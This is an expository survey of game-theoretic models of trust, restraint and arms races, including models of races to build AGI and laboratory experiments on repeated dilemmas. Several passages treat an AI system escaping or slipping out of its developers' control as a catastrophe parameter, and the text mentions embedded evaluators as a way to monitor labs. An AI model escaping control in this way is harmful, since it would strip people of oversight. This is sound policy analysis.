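An actor can show that it is trustworthy by holding back when the stakes are low. In Kydd's model, two sides choose between restraint and racing in two rounds, with lower stakes in the first, and each sees the other's first choice before making its second. Suppose each side thinks there is a one-third chance that the other is trustworthy, and the first round has half the stakes of the second. In the second round, trustworthy sides restrain only if both restrained in the first. Over the two rounds, a trustworthy side can expect a total payoff of about 3.33 if it begins by restraining and 3.17 if it begins by racing. These figures are reversed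 for an untrustworthy side, so each side's first choice reveals whether it is trustworthy.

If the stakes of the first round are too low, an untrustworthy side will restrain in order to cheat later. If they are too high, a trustworthy side will not take the risk. With the same payoffs, the first round separates the two types within these limits:

| Initial trust | First-round stakes, as a share of the second round's |
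|---|---|
| 50% | 67% to 200% |
| 33% | 40% to 67% |
| 20% | 22% to 29% |
| 10% | 10.5% to 11.8% |

However little two rivals trust each other at first, there is always a concession of the right size to build trust. Kydd emphatically drew this conclusion in a 2005 book, and in *Overcoming Mistrust* (2000) he found that small cooperative gestures could also build trust in larger groups. But very distrustful rivals would have to size the concession more precisely than any government could. Two rivals at 10 per cent trust would need to agree that a concession was worth 11 per cent of the final stakes, and not 9 or 13.

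Whether a first step can always separate the types also depends on the payoffs. If racing alone is worth 5 to an untrustworthy side instead of 4, no first step separates the types completely once initial trust falls below about 22 per cent. A very distrustful side expects the other side to race even if it holds back, so both types lose almost the same amount by taking the first step. As with any signal that both types lose equally by sending, an untrustworthy side will be more willing to take the step than a trustworthy one if it gains more from being trusted, and a larger prize makes this problem worse.

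Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model on 321 people, nearly all of them undergraduates, who played for money. The experimenters gave each player the payoffs of a trustworthy or an untrustworthy side, told both players the odds that the other was trustworthy, and varied the stakes of the first round. As Kydd predicted, restraint in the first round was a better sign of trustworthiness when the stakes were higher. Fewer than 60 per cent of the players who showed restraint were trustworthy when the first round's stakes were a fifth of the second's, compared with nearly 85 per cent when they were double. Pairs of trustworthy players also reached mutual restraint most often after a first round with intermediate stakes.

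They did not reach it often, though. Across all levels of initial trust, the best rate was just over 40 per cent, and under high initial trust it was 54 per cent. The model predicted 100 per cent for most of the conditions in the experiment. Some players raced when restraint would have earned them more. These players also judged their partners less accurately, guessing correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for players who showed restraint. Yoder and Haynes see this as some support for offensive realism, which expects states to assume the worst about each other, as a description of how some people behave but not of what reason requires. Experienced officials might do better than students, or they might do worse because they have more at stake than the players, whose mistakes cost less than a dollar.

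*Getting Your Message Across*, a dissertation on how policymakers read an adversary's reassurances, argues that they look for signs that the other side's leaders have risked their own political position. On that view, a large sacrifice by a leader with complete control at home is less persuasive than a modest one that could cause a leader to lose power.

### Osgood's graduated steps

Two tit-for-tat players who are both racing will never stop unless one of them holds back first. The American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), written with the United States and the Soviet Union in mind. He called it graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction, or GRIT.

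One side announces a limited step that reduces the threat to its rival, says the step is part of a deliberate policy, and invites the rival to respond with a step of its own, without bargaining over what that should be. It then takes the step on the announced date, whether or not the rival has promised anything. If the rival responds, the next step can be larger. If the rival does not, the initiator keeps taking small steps for a while, preferably in different fields so that no single part of its defences becomes weak.

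Osgood's plan requires the initiator to keep enough nuclear weapons to retaliate and enough conventional forces to answer a local attack, so a state that followed it would remain heavily armed for years. The rival must be able to verify each step. If the rival tries to exploit one, the initiator should resist firmly at that point and no further, then resume the steps.

By leaving the terms open, GRIT avoids the deadlock Fearon describes, in which patient states hold out for the better of two agreements. Announcing the step in advance makes it harder for the rival to dismiss it as a budget cut or an accident. Osgood, a psychologist, also favored starting small because he thought fear narrows the range of options leaders consider, so even a minor reduction in tension could help them see possibilities they had been ignoring. Kydd's model does not include this effect, since its players reason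 equally well however frightened they are.

The standard objection is that the rival may accept the concession and give nothing back. With the payoffs used above, an actor that holds back while its rival races loses 2 at full stakes. It loses 0.2 on a step one-tenth of that size, so ten unreturned steps lose as much as one complete betrayal. Osgood's limits keep the loss bearable at any one time, but he also asks the initiator to persist without an immediate response, and he cannot say in general when persistence becomes foolish. A rival that does nothing may be exploiting the initiator, or it may be trustworthy but still too suspicious to reciprocate.

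A matching response is also ambiguous, because an untrustworthy rival will return small favours if it expects larger ones to follow. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a general tension between getting a rival to cooperate now and finding out whether it deserves trust later. The more reliably a state rewards restraint, the more reason an untrustworthy rival has to show some, and the less the state learns from that restraint. GRIT's rising scale is a partial remedy, because a rival that is only pretending will at some point be unwilling to match the next step. By then, however, the initiator also has more to lose.

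Supporters of the idea most often point to President Kennedy's halt to atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963 and the American and Soviet withdrawals of short-range nuclear weapons in 1991.

### Giving up the option to race

A side can go beyond signalling by removing its own ability to race. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling argued that having fewer options can strengthen a bargainer. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy believes it will fight. Giving up options can also make a promise believable. Companies benefit from being open to lawsuits, because nobody would lend to a borrower whom no court could force to pay.

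Whether an actor encourages restraint by tying its own hands depends on the game. In the assurance game of the first section, if A destroys its means of racing, B gets 0 by restraining and −1 by racing, so B restrains. In the prisoner's dilemma, B gets 2 by racing against a disarmed A, so it races. Disarming therefore reassures a rival that fears losing, but it encourages a rival that wants to win to race. To restrain the second kind of rival, A would have to commit itself to copying B's choice, so that B gets 0 if it restrains and −4 if it races. A would then need to keep its ability to race and see B's choice in time to match it. In chicken, a side gains by committing itself to racing rather than to restraint.

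Douglass North and Barry Weingast gave the best-known historical example in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989). The Stuart kings of seventeenth-century England found it hard to borrow because they could break their word without penalty. Charles II, for example, stopped paying many of his creditors in 1672. After the revolution of 1688, Parliament controlled taxation and watched over spending, and the Crown later lost the power to dismiss judges at will. Because lenders now had some protection, the weakened Crown could borrow far more than before. The government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697, and the interest on its new long-term loans fell from 14 per cent in 1693 to 3 per cent in the 1730s.

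The timing supports this explanation less well than the totals do. Nathan Sussman and Yishay Yafeh (2006) found that British borrowing costs stayed high and unstable for about four decades after the revolution and moved with wars and political unrest. If lenders did value the new limits, they took a long time to trust them. The limits were also not self-restraint in the full sense, because Parliament's supporters had driven out one king and offered the throne to another, who accepted limits he had not designed.

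John Ikenberry applied a similar argument to states in *After Victory* (2001), a study of the postwar settlements of 1815, 1919 and 1945. A state that has just won a major war may do better to accept rules and joint institutions that limit its use of power than to dominate the others, because domination takes resources and its advantage will fade. Weaker states then have less reason to resist it, and it keeps an order that suits it after its relative strength has declined. Ikenberry thought that this worked best after 1945 and among democracies, whose open politics let partners see decisions coming and try to influence them. But the weaker states that joined were mostly allies. The Soviet Union, the one rival that could have challenged the United States, stayed outside the main institutions, and American membership in them did not stop the nuclear arms race.

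The Norwegian philosopher Jon Elster did much to popularise the idea of self-binding but later doubted that it applied to whole societies. *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) took its title from the hero who has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Elster argued that he and others had pushed the comparison with constitutions too far. A society has no single will, and when a nation seems to bind itself, often one faction is binding its opponents or successors. He cited the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip, who held that people in politics try to bind only others. Elster also argued that a society has nothing like the mast to hold it, since the people who make a constitution, or those who come after them, can usually undo it.

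On this account, the English settlement held because the Crown could not undo it alone. Many of the government's lenders sat in Parliament or had allies there, and a king who defaulted again would have had to ask the same people to approve his taxes.

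## Models of races in which all sides share the disaster

Two rivals who would both die in the same disaster have a reason to avoid it even if neither believes the other's promises. Economists who have modelled such races disagree about whether the shared danger is enough to stop them. In one model, a worse disaster does not slow the race, while in another, restraint becomes possible once the risk is high enough. Most of the models concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most or all human intellectual work, but the reasoning applies to any technology whose failure would harm everyone.

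### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The chance of disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level. A disaster is worth 0 to every team. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the other teams get between 0 and 1, depending on how hostile the teams are to each other. If they are completely hostile, losing is as bad as a disaster.

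Suppose two completely hostile teams know each other's capabilities, and one leads by 0.3. The leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.3 without risking defeat. If it chose more, the other team could win by cutting its own safety, and would rather take that gamble than lose. The chance of disaster is therefore 70 per cent. If the teams are equally capable, neither can choose any safety without risking defeat, so disaster is certain. If the teams are half as hostile, a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.6.

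Suppose that each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. In equilibrium, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If they learn the capabilities before choosing, the average lead is one third and the average chance of disaster rises to 67 per cent, because teams that know they are closely matched take almost no precautions.

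More rivals also raise the danger. With five uninformed teams, each chooses a safety level of only 0.2. A team in a crowded race is less likely to win, so it is less likely to benefit from its own precautions, but the speed it gives up to take them matters as much as before. The result depends on how much a team can gain by cutting corners. If the spread of capabilities is at least twice as wide, two uninformed teams take full precautions, because cutting corners would change the winner too rarely to be worth the risk.

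### When the shared loss outweighs the lead

In that model, a disaster is never worse than losing to a bitter enemy. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), the risks of acceleration can be larger or smaller than the advantage of being first. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. Both know the same facts and agree about the risks.

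Suppose that developing AGI first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. A country that races against a restrained rival is sure to win, and otherwise the odds are even. If the winner raced, both countries also suffer an expected loss from the danger. These illustrative numbers give a country the following payoffs:

| Its choice | Rival's choice | Shared loss of 3 | Shared loss of 6 | Shared loss of 100 |
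|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrain | Restrain | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Race | Restrain | 7 | 4 | −90 |
| Restrain | Race | −1 | −4 | −98 |
| Race | Race | 3 | 0 | −94 |

A country gains 4 by racing against a restrained rival, before subtracting the loss both would share in a disaster. If that loss is 3, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is 6, the game is an assurance game, also called a coordination game. Abraham and colleagues' main result is that restraint becomes stable once the perceived loss from acceleration exceeds the first-mover advantage, though the countries may still race.

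They may still race because the last two rows always differ by 4, however large the loss. The danger here depends only on how the winner behaved, so if the rival is racing, somebody will build dangerous AGI anyway, and a side's own choice affects only who gets the prize. In the first section's tables, a second racer added to the danger, so a bad enough disaster made restraint the better choice even against a racing rival.

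In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) work out how bad the disaster must be before two states would accept a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). They assume that a state that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of its system. *C* is the harm from that disaster relative to the value of a safe win, so *C* = 2 means the disaster is twice as bad as the win is good.

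A state restrains itself against a restrained rival if

*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1,

and against a racing rival if

*C* ≥ [*sW*/(1 − *s*)] × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1.

Here *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, *s* is the safety level of a racing state (0.85), and *q* is the state's chance of losing if both make the same choice. *B* measures how much racing improves a state's odds. It equals (1 − *s*)/σ, where σ stands for uncertainty about what building superintelligence would take. The formulas give these thresholds for *C*:

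| Situation | To restrain if the rival does | To restrain even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level rivals, winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, but *W* = 0.7 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| The same as the first row, but σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Leader with an 88% chance of winning, *W* = 1, σ = 0.1 | any cost | 1.4 |
| That leader's rival | 3.6 | 16.4 |

Two evenly matched rivals in the first row both race if they judge *C* to be below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each holds back whatever the other does. A smaller prize or uncertainty about whether racing would succeed lowers both thresholds.

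The last two rows show a danger in having a cautious leader. If *C* is between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader holds back whatever its rival does, and the rival takes advantage of this by racing. Above 3.6, the rival holds back too. A leader's restraint can therefore encourage or discourage racing, depending on how much its rival fears the disaster.

A state that "pauses" in this model keeps going, more slowly and with no risk, and can still win the race. The players choose only once. Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes to argue that states' estimates of *C* have been rising since 2023. These show that worry has spread, but not that any government puts the disaster at 1.6 times the value of the prize.

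### Why a worse disaster may not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, considers a race that is already under way. Either of two players can deploy AGI at any moment, and the first deployment ends the game. If the system is safe, which has probability π, the deployer gets its value *V* and the other player gets nothing. If it is unsafe, both lose *D*. The deployer also pays a cost *I*. The expected payoffs are:

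- for the deployer, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the other player, −(1 − π)*D*.

A player would rather deploy than watch its rival do so if its payoff from deploying is larger. The disaster term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels, and the decision depends on whether *V* > *I*/π, not on the size of the disaster.

Suppose *I* is 10, π is one half and *D* is 100. Each player wants to deploy first when *V* exceeds 20, but deployment has a positive expected payoff only when *V* exceeds 120. At a value of 60, the deployer expects −30 and the other player −50, so both rush to deploy, although each would get 0 if neither did. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 1,020 but the lower one stays at 20. A greater chance of failure does raise the lower threshold, because a failed system wins no prize. If π falls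 to a quarter, that threshold rises from 20 to 40.

The argument depends on comparing deployment with the rival's deployment rather than with both sides waiting. Tan defends this comparison by arguing that Abraham and colleagues describe players deciding whether to start a race, whereas once a race is under way each player assumes the other will accelerate. The last two rows in Abraham and colleagues' model contain the same cancellation. If the rival is going to race, the best move is the same in both models, but they differ on whether a player should expect the rival to race.

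Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first strike survives as long as its enemy also refrains, so its payoff from waiting is 0 and *D* does not cancel. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if its value exceeded 120, and that threshold rises as the war becomes more destructive. This comparison assumes that the enemy waits, and if a state expected its enemy to strike at once, the nuclear case would look much more like Tan's race.

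A player that believes it is the safer developer has more reason to deploy first. If it thinks its own system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 50 per cent, deploying first lowers the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. With *D* at 100, this reduction is worth 10, which covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy at any positive *V*. Greater fear of disaster makes such a player deploy sooner. Tan's formula thus supports the LessWrong commenter's argument against stopping alone, whichever competitor makes it.

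Tan proposes two remedies, both of which make the payoffs of deploying and waiting differ. The first is a liability that falls only on the deployer. A player that waits avoids it, so it raises the threshold for deployment. A liability of 40 for an unsafe system would raise the threshold from 20 to 60. A liability of 200, twice *D*, would raise it to 220, the level at which deployment is worthwhile when both players' losses are counted. Since nobody could collect after a catastrophe, the developer would have to post the money beforehand and forfeit it if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. Tan concedes that no company or state could post twice the cost of global ruin. A smaller sum would still help, but a player that expects total dominance might give up the deposit.

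The second remedy is to share the prize. If the loser receives a fraction *S* of *V*, the threshold for deployment becomes *I*/[(1 − 2*S*)π]. With the numbers above, a share of about 45 per cent raises the threshold to 220, and with an equal split nobody gains by being first. Tan suggests a treaty under which the winner hands over part of its windfall. This faces the same difficulty as Powell's lottery. If winning brings lasting dominance, the loser needs some reason to believe that the winner will hand it over.

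### Keeping pace with safety

Drew Fudenberg, who helped prove the folk theorem, and Andrew Koh reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026). Their model replaces the single decision to deploy with a continuous choice of speed. Each of two firms advances its capability at a speed between 0 (a complete pause) and 1 (a flat-out race), which it can change at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in making the technology safe, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits arrives at a hazard rate λ, which may increase with the firm's lead over the threshold. A constant hazard rate of 0.3 means a 26 per cent chance of disaster over one unit of time.

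Firm *i*'s profit is e^(α*Aᵢ* − β*Aⱼ*), where *Aᵢ* is its own capability and *Aⱼ* is its rival's. Profit rises at a proportional rate of α as the firm's own capability grows and falls at a rate of β as its rival's grows. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They discount future profits at a rate *r*. Pacing means advancing along the safety threshold at speed *g*.

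Consider two level firms at the threshold, with the same hazard everywhere above it. Per unit of current profit, the values of pacing and racing together for ever are

- both pace: 1/[*r* − *g*(α − β)]
- both race: 1/[*r* − (α − β) + λ].

By racing together, the firms gain (1 − *g*)(α − β) in profit growth and take on a hazard of λ. Both are better off pacing if λ is greater than this gain, which is the lower cutoff.

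The upper cutoff applies to a firm leading a rival that always races. By slowing to speed *g*, the leader gives up growth at a rate of (1 − *g*)α but avoids the hazard for as long as it stays ahead. It therefore slows down if λ is greater than (1 − *g*)α. This cutoff is higher because a firm that slows alone loses ground to its rival.

With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table uses a discount rate of 3, as in one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples.

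| Hazard | Both race | Both pace | Leader paces, rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.333 |
| 1.2 | 0.313 | 0.400 | 0.333 |

The last column gives the value to a leader of pacing until its rival catches up, when it can no longer pace. The leader gains by starting to pace if this value is higher than the value of racing.

At a hazard of 0.3, permanent pacing is impossible. Either firm can guarantee itself at least 0.435 by racing, and both earn more by racing together than by pacing together, so the firms are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Outsiders lose from the racing, because Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms count only their own lost profits. If firms also cared about the harm to society, pacing would be easier to sustain.

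At 0.7, racing and pacing are both equilibria. The firms prefer to pace together, but a firm that expects its rival to race should race too. At 1.2, always racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a leader would slow down even against a racing rival. Slowing reduces the danger because the leader's capability determines how far the technology has outrun safety. If a firm that is level with a racing rival slows down, the rival takes the lead and the danger stays the same, which is Tan's cancellation again.

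If firms discount profits at 10 per cent a year, one unit of time in the example is 30 years, and the cutoffs correspond to disaster risks of about 1.7 and 3.3 per cent a year. Only firms facing a risk of at least 1.7 per cent a year could keep to a pacing arrangement.

Fudenberg and Koh also give an example in which the hazard rises with distance from the safety threshold and has the same effect on the value of racing as a constant hazard of 0.9. One firm is at the threshold, slightly ahead of the other. If the leader races from the start, it gets 0.3448. If it slows until its rival catches up, and the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396, because the temporary safety is worth less than the lost lead. If the rival instead began pacing once it had caught up, the leader would get about 0.370, which is more than it gets by racing from the start.

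In the pacing equilibrium, the leader waits for its rival, and the two then move together along the threshold. Grim trigger can also sustain pacing. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, so a hazard of 0.3 no longer rules out pacing.

But the firms must start pacing before safety falls too far behind. Capabilities already above the safety threshold remain dangerous during a pause, and the firms give up growth while they wait. At a hazard of 0.7, two evenly matched firms will wait only if safety can catch up within about 0.07 units of time, or two years on the conversion above. At 1.2, they will wait up to about five and a half years. If safety would take longer than that to catch up, both race permanently, even though the risk is high enough that they would have paced if they had started at the threshold.

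### Progress that rivals cannot see

AI companies usually have more capable models in the laboratory than on sale. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a lag between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival sees the capability only when it is deployed, and it begins to earn profit and create risk only then. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds a lead that its rival may never close, because the rival can go no faster.

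Below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible however short the lag, while above the upper cutoff it can survive a lag of any length. Between the two, it can survive lags only up to a maximum length. With the numbers used above and a constant hazard of 0.7, that maximum is about 0.20 units of time, or six years. At a hazard of 0.55, it is about 15 months. Secrecy therefore does the most damage where the risk is only just high enough to justify restraint. Firms in that position could benefit from letting outsiders track their internal progress, and Fudenberg and Koh mention embedded evaluators of the kind that Anthropic committed to admitting in September 2026.

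Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that information makes a race more dangerous. In their model, teams learn about each other's capabilities and then choose once, so a team can use the information only to decide how much safety to sacrifice. Information helps in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where a firm can respond when it sees its rival speed up. Tan expects monitoring to have both effects. It would make the race safer while each player could see that its rival was years from success, but near the end a player that saw its rival about to win might deploy an unsafe system first.

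### When stopping is final

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, July 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, assumes that both firms advance at full speed until they stop, and that they cannot restart. Only further development creates danger, so the danger ends when both have stopped, and the firms keep the profits from what they have built.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both will stop. In one example, a firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate of 0.5, its rival's progress lowers it at a rate of 0.25, and the hazard rises over time. Both firms stop when the hazard reaches 0.5, since whichever stops first knows that the other will see this and prefer to stop too once it is the only one continuing. Both would have earned more by stopping together at a hazard of 0.25, but if one had stopped then, its rival could have continued until the hazard reached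 0.5.

If news of a stop takes time to arrive, the firm that stops first falls behind while the danger continues. In one example, the hazard is constant at 1 and the firms discount the future at 10 per cent per unit of time. If a firm takes more than 15 units on average to learn that its rival has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. With a hazard of 0.6, the limit falls to seven units. If the unit is a year, 15 units is a very long time for a halt to go unnoticed, but a hazard of 1 is also extreme, since it means a 63 per cent chance of disaster within a year.

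Faster news leads to a different problem, a war of attrition, in which each side holds out hoping the other will give way first. Both firms want the race to end, but the last to stop keeps the lead it gained before the news arrived. If detection is fast enough, this lead is small and neither firm holds out for long. The expected overshoot then shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay in detection.

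Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm suspects the other might be irrational and never stop. In the example with a hazard of 1 and an average delay of two units, every equilibrium ends in disaster if each firm thinks there is less than about a 9 per cent chance that its rival is rational. Between 9 and 17 per cent, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster. Above 17 per cent, a rational firm gains by stopping first, and the chance that two rational firms race endlessly falls quickly as trust rises. These thresholds are low because the technology is so dangerous that a firm loses little by stopping, and firms would need more trust to stop if the technology were less dangerous.

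When trust is low, a modest improvement in monitoring could end mutual restraint that a large improvement would support. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 per cent chance that its rival is rational. If news about the rival takes about three units of time to arrive, both can stop together at the start. If it takes one unit, each prefers to keep going until it has seen the other stop, so neither stops. If it takes less than about half a unit, stopping first becomes worthwhile.

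### Why the models disagree

Tan concludes that the size of a shared disaster cannot deter a race, while Fudenberg and Koh conclude that a high enough risk can. Each conclusion follows from its model's assumptions.

| | Tan | Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What a player expects if it holds back | Its rival will deploy | Its rival may hold back too |
| Whether a player can reverse its choice | No, the first deployment ends the game | Yes, at any time |
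| What a player can do with news of its rival | Deploy first | Match its rival's speed |
| What the loser gets | Nothing in the basic version | Lower profits, but still some |

The first row matters most. If Tan's players expected each other to wait, the payoff from waiting would be 0, *D* would not cancel, and neither would deploy until *V* exceeded 120. If Fudenberg and Koh's firms were level and each was certain that the other would race, neither could reduce the danger by slowing down. The other rows help determine which expectation is reasonable. A player can count on its rival's restraint if it could detect a breach early enough for a response to matter. That is impossible when the first to deploy takes the whole prize permanently.

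In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that the first developer of AGI could dominate everyone else, and if it could not, the losers might catch up. They accept that racing may be warranted against an opponent that is certain to race, but think such certainty is implausible, partly because a state's own conduct affects what its opponent does. This is a strong objection to treating the rival's deployment as given, at least early in a race. It is weaker at the last moment, when a player may have no time left to influence anyone.

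Researchers also disagree about whether the harm would fall equally on both sides. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that if superintelligence gave its owner decisive military superiority, a race for it would raise the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game. An attack meant to stop the leader would hit the leader hardest. Because this harm would be unequal, it would not cancel in Tan's equation, and it would discourage a player from getting ahead much as liability does in Tan's model. The attack could also start a war that neither side wanted.

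Whether a step can be reversed depends on the step. A company that pauses training can resume it, but nobody can recall a model that has escaped control or whose files are freely available. Fudenberg and Koh's September model therefore fits decisions about training better, and Tan's fits a final, irreversible deployment. The same race could include both situations, with years in which rivals can watch and match each other followed by a short period in which they cannot.

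Restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model also depends on safety research advancing at the same speed whether or not the firms do. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report a common argument against this from supporters of racing, who say researchers may need more capable systems, both to study and to help with the work, before they can learn how to make such systems safe. If so, a pause also slows the rise of the safety threshold, and firms would have to wait longer for it to catch up. With a hazard of 0.7, the firms in the example would wait only two years, so halving the speed of safety research during a pause could make them give up and race.

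## Experiments with money games, surveys and simulated crises

Many of the models described so far have two equilibria, one where both sides hold back and one where both race, and theory alone doesn't settle which one the players will reach. Experiments can at least show what people do when they face such a choice under rules everyone knows.

### Why an equilibrium is not enough

Dal Bó and Fréchette (2011), in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, had 266 New York University undergraduates play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in pairs for money. After each round, a computer randomly determined whether the pair would play another. The chance of another round, which works like a discount factor, was 1/2 in some sessions and 3/4 in others. When a game ended, the players got new partners and started again. Each played between 23 and 77 games, enough to see how behaviour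 changed with practice.

A player got 50 points by racing alone, 12 by restraining alone and 25 if both raced. Mutual restraint was worth 32, 40 or 48 points, depending on the session. The grim trigger formula (T − R)/(T − P) gives threshold discount factors of 0.72, 0.40 and 0.08, respectively. Restraint was therefore impossible in equilibrium in only one of the six combinations of payoff and continuation probability, the one with R = 32 and a 1/2 chance of another round. The table gives the share of players who restrained in the first round, across all games.

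| Chance of another round | R = 32 | R = 40 | R = 48 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 10% | 19% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 26% | 61% | 85% |

Where restraint was not an equilibrium, the share of players who began with it fell from 29 per cent in the earliest games to under 6 per cent in late ones. In the other five combinations, the average share rose only from 39 to 50 per cent, and in some of them the share fell.

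The difference lies in how sure a player must be that the partner will also show restraint. Suppose R = 32, there is a 3/4 chance of another round, and each player picks either grim trigger or permanent racing. Against a partner using grim trigger, grim trigger earns 128 points on average and racing earns 125. Against a partner who always races, grim trigger earns 87 and racing earns 100. A player who shows restraint gains 3 points if the partner does too and loses 13 if not, so restraint earns more on average only if at least 81 per cent of partners also restrain themselves. With R = 40 the threshold drops to 27 per cent, and with R = 48 to 16 per cent.

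Game theorists call restraint risk dominant if it is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to restrain or race. In sessions where restraint was risk dominant, the share of players who began with it rose from 47 to 71 per cent. In sessions where restraint was an equilibrium but not risk dominant, the share fell from 31 to 22 per cent. But in three of the nine sessions where restraint was risk dominant, it was less common in the last game than in the first.

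Dal Bó and Fréchette cite work by Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo in which changing only S, the payoff from restraining alone, changed how often people restrained, even though S does not affect the grim trigger threshold. Two rivals could therefore have an arrangement that is enforceable in theory and still race, because the side that stopped alone would lose too much.

Players also learned from the partners they happened to meet. In every combination, players whose last partner had opened with restraint were more likely to do so themselves, by 34 percentage points in one case. Groups facing identical payoffs could therefore come to differ in how much restraint they showed.

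Later work supports the main result. Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from many such experiments in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018) and concluded that restraint becomes common only when it is profitable even for players who are quite unsure of their partners. In an earlier experiment, *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó compared games of random length with games of a known, fixed length. He found more restraint when nobody knew which round would be the last, as the argument about unravelling from a known final round predicts.

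### Mistakes and second chances

In the theory of repeated games, errors can set off long chains of retaliation. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) deliberately added errors to games played by 384 people at Harvard. A player who showed restraint gave up 2 points, and the partner gained between 3 and 8, depending on the session. The chance of another round was 7/8, and in most sessions the computer reversed one move in eight. Players saw what their partner had done but not what the partner had intended.

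Players again showed restraint more often where it could be an equilibrium, in 49 to 61 per cent of rounds, compared with 32 per cent where only permanent racing was an equilibrium. They were also slow to retaliate. After a partner's first breach, they continued to show restraint 63 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 13 to 42 per cent in comparable games without errors. Few used tit for tat, the winner of Axelrod's tournaments. Players using the most common restrained strategies responded only after two or three breaches, and these strategies earned more than racing where restraint was an equilibrium.

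When the payoff from restraint was highest, players chose it 78 per cent of the time without errors, 82 per cent when the computer reversed one move in sixteen, and 59 per cent when it reversed one in eight. Only the more frequent errors visibly reduced restraint. In every version, a substantial number of players appeared to race throughout, even where this earned them little.

Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* in 2016, the only replication listed in the paper's entry in FORRT's atlas of repeated studies. It is less clear how far the result extends to dangerous rivalries. At 30 points to the dollar, a player who overlooked a real breach lost a few cents and kept playing. The same leniency is much riskier when a single breach could decide the contest.

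### A loss that falls on the whole group

Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) added a disaster, which none of these games included, in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma*, an experiment modelled on climate change. They gave each member of a six-person group €40. In each of ten rounds, a player could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the account reached €120 by the end, everyone kept whatever they had left. If not, everyone faced a stated chance of losing it all. Ten groups played at each level of risk.

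| Chance of losing everything | Expected money if all give €20 | Expected money if nobody gives | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The groups were right not to pay at 10 per cent, even though all of them failed, because averting so small a risk cost more than it was worth. The same is true for Fudenberg and Koh's firms below their lower cutoff. At 50 per cent, paying and not paying left the groups equally well off on average.

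The result at 90 per cent is more troubling. If the other five players each gave €20, a player who gave nothing would swap a certain €20 for an expected €4, so nobody gained by withholding. Half the groups missed the target anyway, most of them by a small amount, so they gave up most of the money needed and still faced a 90 per cent chance of losing the rest. Everyone knew the target, the odds and what the others had given so far, which is more than a rival in a real race would usually know.

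In *Climate Negotiations under Scientific Uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) looked at what happens when players know less. Ten players could each put up to 20 chips into a pool, and each would lose €15 if the total fell short of a threshold. A player's first ten chips cost 10 cents each and the rest cost €1 each. Every chip in the pool also paid each player 5 cents. Before contributing, the players could propose a target and make non-binding pledges.

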